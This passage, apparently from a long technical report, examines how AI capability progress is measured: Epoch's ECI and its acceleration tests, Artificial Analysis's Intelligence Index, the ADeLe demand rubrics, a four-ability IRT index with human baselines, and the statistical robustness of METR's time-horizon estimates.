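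When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, the bend fell in April 2024. Progress was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after, or roughly 8 and 16 points on today's scale. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the increase fell to about 1.7-fold. Their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations where progress was steady, so the bend alone would be weak evidence.

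*AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration of the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizons in October 2024. The time horizons provide some support for the ECI result, although the two accelerations differ in size and date.

For a stricter test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then moved forward one release and repeated the test. This method penalises flexible curves that fit the past well but forecast badly.

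They applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so there is good evidence of an acceleration but not of its exact form.

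The three measures that agree are not independent. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are all also in the ECI, and METR's tasks overlap in subject with the ECI's programming benchmarks. Epoch points out that computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

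A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained for those conditions. The data also included only about a year from before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

In the ECI data as of September 2026, scores rose by 14 points a year among record-setting reasoning models and 6 points a year among record-setting non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. A single trend line with one bend can't include a jump, so the jump gets fitted as faster growth. This may be why the fitted bend falls several months before any reasoning model existed.

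From June to the start of September 2026, no model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, which by then was almost 3 points below the trend line for reasoning models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to a dashboard by Globaia. The September trend predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. The new score is about five months ahead of that trend and at the top of the range. At a constant pace, a score this high would be unusual but not extraordinary, since one result in twenty should be above the range, and a single release isn't enough to show whether progress has sped up again.

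### An average whose tests keep changing

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a rival measure called the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of test scores and doesn't estimate difficulty. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index covered nine tests in November 2026, and knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks each had a quarter of the weight. The score on one of the nine tests, worth 15% of the index, is itself an Elo rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

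Within one version of the index, this is a sensible way to rank models. They all take the same tests under the same conditions, so there are no missing scores to fill in or scaffold differences to correct for. But scores from different versions aren't comparable, because the company replaces tests once they saturate. A model that scores 90%, 80% and 70% on three tests has an average of 80%. If the easiest test is replaced by one on which the model scores 15%, its average drops to 55%, even though the model hasn't changed.

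The company has changed its tests often. Of the tests in the index in January 2026, only AA-Omniscience was still there in November, in a revised version. It measures knowledge and the tendency to make things up. Harder or newer editions had replaced several of the others.

The top score has changed accordingly. It was 69 in August 2025, according to the blogger datamager. VentureBeat reports that the leading models scored 73 on the version in use at the end of 2025, but 50 or less on version 4.0, which came out in January 2026. By August 2026 the leading model scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

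| | August 2025 | Late 2025 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on the Intelligence Index | 69 | 73 | 50 | 63 |

Plotting these numbers would make AI look worse in August 2026 than a year earlier, although the best ECI score rose from 150 to 162.5 over that year. A change of grader can also shift the average. The August update introduced new AI graders for some tests and a new edition of another, which raised scores slightly.

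Retesting old models on the new tests would help only partly. Models from 2023 would score close to zero on tests designed for the agents of late 2026, so their scores would not show the differences between them. In November 2026, Globaia switched its chart of progress from the Intelligence Index to the ECI because version 5 of the Intelligence Index covered only the newest models.

Artificial Analysis has reached a similar conclusion. Its *AI Trends* now charts progress over time with a separate Progress Index, estimated with item response theory, and the company keeps the average for comparing current models. This split is reasonable, and it is telling because the company has every reason to defend the average, its best-known number.

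An evaluator using a rating model must decide whether new benchmarks can change old ratings. Datamager fitted a rating model to Artificial Analysis's published scores and froze each AI model's rating once it was set, while Epoch lets old ratings change. Frozen ratings make the history easier to read, but they preserve early mistakes, which carry over to each new benchmark through the models that link it to the scale. Refitting can correct these mistakes, but it also causes small revisions, like the one that put GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Refitting seems better for a trend that may trigger safety measures, provided that the evaluator also keeps the old versions for comparison.

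### Weaknesses of fitting whole-benchmark scores

A benchmark enters the ECI as one number, however many questions it contains. If its σ is 10 percentage points, it has roughly the weight of 25 independent questions, whether it contains 66 or 16,000. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, because each half would count as a full benchmark, even though no model had answered a new question.

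If two benchmarks are equally informative, a model whose coding score implies an ability of 150 and whose mathematics score implies 156 gets a rating of about 153. Splitting the mathematics benchmark in two raises the rating to 154, a difference equal to almost a month of progress at the current pace. The interval also narrows, because the fit treats one strength in mathematics as two separate pieces of evidence.

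Including several similar benchmarks has the same effect as splitting one. Three of the five benchmarks that Epoch ran itself for the 2025 data were in mathematics. If progress in mathematics is unusually fast, an index with many mathematics benchmarks will rise faster than one with few.

New benchmarks cause a different error. When all models score close to zero, the results cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then tends to overestimate the difficulty. To show why the difficulty is so uncertain, the following table compares two imaginary benchmarks, one with a difficulty of 160 and the other with a difficulty of 175 and a shallower slope.

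| Model's ability | Score if difficulty is 160 and slope 0.21 | Score if difficulty is 175 and slope 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1% | 3% |
| 145 | 4% | 5% |
| 150 | 11% | 8% |
| 160 | 50% | 18% |

For models with abilities up to 150, the two possibilities differ by no more than 3 percentage points, which is less than the usual noise. But if the next model scores 50%, that result alone would imply an ability of 160 in one case and 175 in the other. Its other scores reduce this error, but the first model to do well on a new benchmark can still be rated too high until more results come in. The best models are usually the first to do well on the hardest benchmarks, so this error would affect the models people look at to see whether progress is accelerating.

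Scaffolds are harder to correct for. Epoch uses a consistent set-up for the benchmarks it runs itself, but it takes most scores from outside sources, where one model may have had better tools than another. For the 2025 data, if a model had results under several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. They also left out the many agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified, which avoids the worst distortions. But the formula has no term for the scaffold, so any benefit from a better one counts as ability. In Ge and colleagues' data on coding agents, the difference between two scaffolds was larger than the difference between two successive Claude models. If scaffolds improve every year, some of the ECI's upward trend is due to them.

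Developers may also train for particular benchmarks, or publish only their good results. To look for this, Ho and colleagues compared models' ratings on benchmarks that large developers had reported in their own publications with their ratings on benchmarks the developers hadn't reported. Models rated 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference was not statistically significant. With only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Epoch reduces the problem by including its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model did well.

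Finally, an evaluator can't use whole-benchmark scores to find flaws inside a benchmark, such as a leaked question or a wrong answer key. Wrong keys lower the ratings of the strongest models most.

For dangerous capabilities, the greatest concern is that a general index can miss a specialised model. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, so a model trained for cyberattacks could look unremarkable. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, and the cyber index includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Epoch scales all these indexes to the level of the general one, so a model with a general rating of 155 and a mathematics rating of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model rated 160 overall. The indexes can therefore show that a particular model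 is unusually good at hacking for its general ability, but not whether AI models as a group are better at hacking than at mathematics.

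## ADeLe and the four-axis index, which rate several abilities

The ECI gives each model one number, although a model can be much better at some kinds of work than at others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham examined how much of the variation in benchmark scores one number can explain. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains, and so on.

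The first component explained about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it amounts to general capability. The second, the "Claudiness" factor that Ho and colleagues cite, was much smaller, and only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components of random data. Models score high on it if they do relatively well on tests in which agents do office work, operate a computer or play the factory-building game *Factorio*, and relatively poorly on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components looked like noise.

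The figure of one half is rough. Burnham filled gaps in the response table using the scores of similar models, which probably overstates the general component. The other half of the variation includes both measurement noise and real differences in skill.

Burnham offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all tasks, and developers can improve only that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a dangerous skill could improve much faster than the others only in the contingent one. Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

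### A jump that one number hides

Suppose an index has ten benchmarks, nine that test general ability and one that tests hacking. Each has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1 on the ECI's scale. A new model is one point better than its predecessor in general ability and 15 points better at hacking.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 155 | 156 |
| Hacking ability | 155 | 170 |
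| Score on each general benchmark | 50% | 52% |
| Score on the hacking benchmark | 50% | 82% |
| Average score | 50% | 55% |
| One-number rating | 155 | 157.2 |

The one-number rating is the ability at which the predicted average equals the actual average. It rises by 2.2 points, about two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, while hacking ability rises by more than a year's worth.

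An evaluator who looks for large prediction errors would still find the jump, because the fit predicts that a model rated 157.2 will score 55% on the hacking benchmark and the new model scored 82%. But if nobody had run that benchmark on the new model, its rating would rise by one point and there would be no error to find.

### Rating tasks with rubrics

One way to avoid this problem is to decide in advance which abilities matter and rate each one separately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) do this with ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They posted a first version in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

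ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each describing how much of one ability a task requires. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Demand levels run from 0 to 5+. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The researchers estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, or one in 10,000 at level 5. They used this as a rule of thumb for all 18 scales but have not yet calibrated the levels by testing people.

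GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. This is its rating of a question about a 58-year-old man:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, length |
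| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows |
| 0 | Abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

A question's difficulty in ADeLe depends on the rubric and whoever applies it, rather than on which agents took the question, as in item response theory. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 of GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.74, so the choice of rater makes some difference.

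The ratings also show that benchmarks often measure something other than what their names suggest. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but attention was the only demand that was both substantial and varied across its questions.

### Fitting an ability profile

To rate an agent's knowledge of natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that rate no higher on any other scale. This excludes the question about the 58-year-old man, which demands even more knowledge of applied sciences. They group the remaining questions by level, calculate the agent's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The agent's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. They calculate this as the area under the curve, which is usually almost equal to that level. Repeating the process for all 18 scales produces the agent's ability profile.

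Llama-3.1-405B has an ADeLe ability rating of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions, 62% of which it solved. If an evaluator added 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its rating would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. New agents can't change the rating either, because the fit uses only one agent's results. A trend in ADeLe ratings would not need the revisions that Epoch makes when it refits the ECI.

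The method is weak at the top of the scale. The strongest models in the study still solved many level-5 questions, so on some scales their curves hadn't fallen to 50%. To complete the curves, the researchers assumed that success drops to zero at an imaginary level 20 and gave this assumption half the weight in the fit, so ratings above 5 are partly guesswork. Today's models are far stronger, and measuring them would require harder questions and higher levels, which the researchers plan to add.

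The ratings also don't fully separate the abilities. A question at level 4 in both logic and natural sciences counts towards both ratings, so a weakness in one ability can lower the rating for the other.

Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these. Profiles can also explain scores that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek got very different results on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning:

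| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% |
| GPQA | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% |

The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, while OlymMATH Hard requires about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more scientific knowledge.

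### Predicting success on new tasks

Comparing a model's profile with a task's demands gives a rough forecast. For more exact forecasts, the researchers trained a separate random forest (which averages many decision trees) for each model to estimate its chance of success from a question's 19 numbers. They compared this method with a random forest that used the average meaning of the question's words, and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The table gives the AUC for each method, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the better ones, as reported by Zhou and colleagues in the 2025 version.

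| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word meanings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand levels had a higher AUC than the one based on word meanings. It matched the fine-tuned Llama's AUC after four seconds of training, compared with 300 hours for the Llama. Its lead in AUC grew as the questions became less familiar. Its predicted probabilities were also more accurate throughout, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

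Krsteski and Meyer's criticism of AUC applies less here because each AUC covers only one model, so a predictor that knew only the model's average score would get 0.5. But part of the success probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

Predictions for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks. The AUC for OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. The researchers blame a shortage of very hard questions and training data that lacks some combinations of demands. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities would face both problems, because they concern the strongest models and unfamiliar tasks.

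Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in its summary *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number appears to be the AUC for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions.

Other work has begun to use ADeLe. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the propensities of AI systems, uses ADeLe's demand levels to predict from a prompt how likely a model is to fail, before the model answers. ADeLe's current rubrics cover only text questions and include no scale for hacking or other dangerous skills. The method would therefore miss the jump in the example above unless the jump also raised a more general ability, such as logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to write rubrics for safety, which seems the most useful extension for dangerous skills.

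### Four abilities, with people on the same scales

Researchers can infer abilities from patterns in the scores instead of defining them in advance. The ADeLe Team notes that one analysis of language models found three abilities, another found one and Burnham's found two. These counts differ partly because such methods detect only abilities on which the tested models vary. If no model can yet carry out a certain kind of attack, that skill causes no variation in the scores, and the analysis can't find it.

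People and AI models differ greatly, so including people in the data can reveal abilities that comparing only models would miss. On VPCT, a test of visual reasoning about physics, three volunteers solved nearly every problem, while many models struggle. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scores 95%, while highly educated people from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. A single scale can't represent both results, because it implies that whoever has the higher rating does better on every benchmark.

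In 2026 a group of researchers therefore extended the ECI to four abilities and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They used multidimensional IRT, in which each test-taker has several abilities and each benchmark has a slope, or loading, for each of them:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

Here c is the score from guessing, which the researchers set in advance. The loadings a₁ to a₄ are all positive, and b is the difficulty that the weighted abilities are compared with.

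In this formula, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If a benchmark weights two abilities equally, a model with abilities of 3 and −1 gets the same predicted score as one with 1 and 1. That may be wrong for a cyberattack in which an agent must both find a flaw and stay undetected. The researchers tried a version that requires all the abilities at once, but the fit did not converge.

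Even the simpler version had trouble, because only 6% of the response table was filled. Many combinations of abilities and loadings explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The researchers added two assumptions to fix the axes:

- Experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members.
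- A new model is probably better than earlier ones in the same family, and more so the longer the gap between them. The scores can override this.

With both assumptions, all the runs agreed on the axes. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
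| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to weapons | Probably above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

In the four-axis index, benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI define a separate axis. The researchers had to leave eight such benchmarks out of their one-ability version.

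The comparisons with people are uncertain because four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, yet explained the data as well as the other six. In those four runs, the best models were below average people in fluid intelligence and close to passing every group in agentic capabilities. Some human scores also come from very few people. For instance, the skilled generalists' score on a set of difficult mathematics problems comes from one computer science student who doesn't especially like mathematics.

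The second assumption makes newer models look better when they have few scores, so it may account for part of any progress measured over time.

The four-ability model predicted left-out scores far better than a one-ability model did. But that test included the human groups and the benchmarks that people find easy, which a single scale was bound to handle badly, so the result doesn't show that evaluators need four numbers to compare AI models with each other.

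### The case for one number

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. ADeLe's results also suggest that a few numbers contain most of the predictive information. When Zhou and colleagues gave their predictor only six of its 19 inputs, the AUC generally fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

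A second reason is that estimating several abilities takes a lot of data. The average test-taker in the four-ability index had about six scores, which is very few for estimating four abilities. ADeLe avoids this problem by asking each agent thousands of questions. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives almost the same profiles as the full set, but even that would be expensive to run on agents that work for hours on each task.

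More ratings also mean more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator tests each of 18 independent ratings for an acceleration, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 60%. A stricter threshold for each test would lower this chance but make real accelerations harder to detect.

But the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Epoch AI notes that they are higher when benchmarks cover models released years apart, since a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything. The correlations are less useful for judging whether two current models with the same overall rating are equally good at hacking, and they don't show whether the next model's skills will rise together.

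One number is therefore a reasonable summary of general progress, but it gives poor warning of a particular danger. Separate ratings for a few dangerous skills, chosen in advance and each based on enough tasks to measure the skill well, would give better warning. Choosing the skills in advance limits false alarms and ensures that evaluators look for a skill even before any model has it.

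## METR's time horizon, which takes difficulty from human working time

METR, the evaluation organisation whose time horizons Ho and colleagues compared with the ECI, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, rather than by a rubric as ADeLe does. Each agent's rating is therefore a length of time, such as 59 minutes or 12 hours.

### From timed attempts to a horizon

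Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores every attempt. Some examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
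| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program that does it |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

To time most of the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same tools as the agents and paid bonuses for success and speed. On tasks of a minute or more, 286 of their 558 attempts succeeded. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

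Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. This is the two-parameter model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that each agent, rather than each task, has its own slope β. Some tasks belong to the same family, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that large families don't dominate.

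The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so β(log h − log t) = log 4, and therefore

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.595. One quarter to the power 1/0.595 is 0.097, so the 80% horizon is 0.097 times the 50% horizon, or about 70 minutes. The next table compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study.

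| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 59 minutes | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Predicted success on a 1-hour task | 50% | 81% |
| Predicted success on an 8-hour task | 11% | 56% |
| Predicted success on a 30-hour task | 3% | 37% |

Doubling a task's length halves Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds of success but cuts Opus 4.6's by a third. This difference is why the 50% horizon grew twelvefold between the two models while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold.

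Kwa and colleagues borrowed the curve from item response theory, but they set each task's difficulty from human working time instead of estimating it from agents' results. METR can therefore fit each agent separately, and a new release doesn't change old ratings, whereas it can when Epoch refits the ECI. If the human times are right, two agents can also be compared without having attempted any of the same tasks.

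The drawback is that METR's fit can't account for a task being harder for AI than its length suggests. Across all tasks, average success falls closely in line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.83). But after Kwa and colleagues controlled for length, the agents' results still had an average correlation of 0.40 with each other, so agents tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Models that estimate difficulty from AI results, such as BRIDGE, can use this information.

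### The trend, and the shortage of long tasks

The original study covered 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. Across these models, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. Among the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 104 days, but there were too few of them to tell whether the trend had changed.

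In January 2026 METR replaced the task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, METR already described the new suite as nearly saturated and called for longer tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. The result is still evidence of faster progress. At the original pace, the horizon would have risen from 59 minutes to about 3 hours in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, well below the interval's lower end. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, that forecast already seemed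 much too low.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as the last point on the old chart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research. The new evaluations included more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The full title of METR's post adds that AI R&D-relevant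 capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Adding longer tasks lets evaluators measure longer horizons, but the difficulty of those tasks is harder to measure. To fit a 40-hour horizon, an evaluator needs tasks both shorter and longer than 40 hours, and few people will spend two working weeks on a timed test, so more of the difficulties have to be estimated. In Time Horizon 1.1, 29% of tasks already lacked a valid measured time, and Cotra notes that these are more often the long ones.

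### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

As the suite ran out of hard tasks, the results became more sensitive to the statistical method. In March 2026 METR published a detailed check, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the suite's upper limit of difficulty.

The check followed the discovery that METR's program had mistakenly included regularization, a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of a strong agent's results come from tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds, so a flatter curve that stays close to those results crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

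Failures on very short tasks have the same effect, and here there is no mistake to correct. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. The fitting program penalizes a failure ten times as heavily where the curve predicts 99.9% success as where it predicts 50%. It reduces this penalty by making the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

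An agent's 50% time horizon can fall when the agent becomes more reliable. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The hypothetical agent does at least as well as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon, the headline rating, fell by a quarter, from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

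Taken literally, the shallow curve also gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on broken tasks and on the choice of curve.

METR tried about ten alternative methods. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, since people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. Some use curves that allow more failures on easy tasks. Others minimise squared errors instead of maximising likelihood, or average the success rate over tasks of similar length. Among the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold and its 80% horizon twofold. Most of the alternatives shortened the 50% horizons of recent models, while those of older models generally changed less.

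METR compared methods by removing one family of tasks at a time, fitting each agent's curve to the rest and checking the curve's predictions against the results on the missing family. Predictions were most accurate when all agents shared one slope. METR had first tried pulling the slopes towards their average, and predictions kept improving as it pulled harder. An agent's own slope depends on relatively few results, including the rare failures on easy tasks, and the errors in estimating it evidently outweigh any real differences between agents.

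Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this on data from 26 models. The common slope predicted results on unseen tasks more accurately than separate slopes by 11 of 12 measures.

If all agents share one slope, METR's formula becomes the Rasch model, with difficulties taken from human working time. For any given slope, more successes on the same tasks can then only lengthen an agent's horizon, whereas with separate slopes, succeeding on easy tasks can shorten it. Agents also rank the same at 50% as at 80%, which separate slopes don't guarantee. A small drawback is that agents affect each other's ratings, though only through the slope. With a common slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 8.4 hours instead of 12. The common-slope horizon seems the better headline figure, given how well the model predicts.

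### Private tasks, noisy times and the choice of tasks

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, a small set of machine learning research problems that METR counts as eight-hour tasks.

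| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks, so the improvement is probably real, even though it looks like leakage. If so, the shorter horizon isn't more correct than the longer one. Leaving out RE-Bench removes some of the tasks most relevant to AI speeding up AI research, which is one of the dangers METR wants to track. The episode mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. At a doubling time of four months, the two horizons differ by about three months of progress.

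The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts usually brings the error below a factor of 1.7.

Errors in the recorded times don't simply cancel out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. If an agent solves a task recorded at 20 hours that really takes 12, its 50% horizon comes out too long. If an agent fails a task recorded at 10 minutes that really takes an hour, it appears to have failed an easy task, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

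METR used two methods to estimate this bias. Counting every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task reduced recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds artificial noise to the times, measures how much the horizons change and extrapolates back to zero noise. The table gives the resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 in hours.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
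|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The four curves nearly agree after the adjustment. The common slope barely needs adjusting, which also counts in its favour. But the adjustment is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a true effect anywhere from zero to a 60% reduction for the strongest models.

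These figures all fall within or just below the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because of the choice of tasks, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to about 30 hours, and tasks of similar length differ in subject and in how tidy they are. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws random task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. If a draw includes several eight-hour tasks at which the agent excels, the resulting horizon is much longer.

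Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every agent's horizon together. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion about errors in the human working times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Errors as large as the typical difference between two people could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

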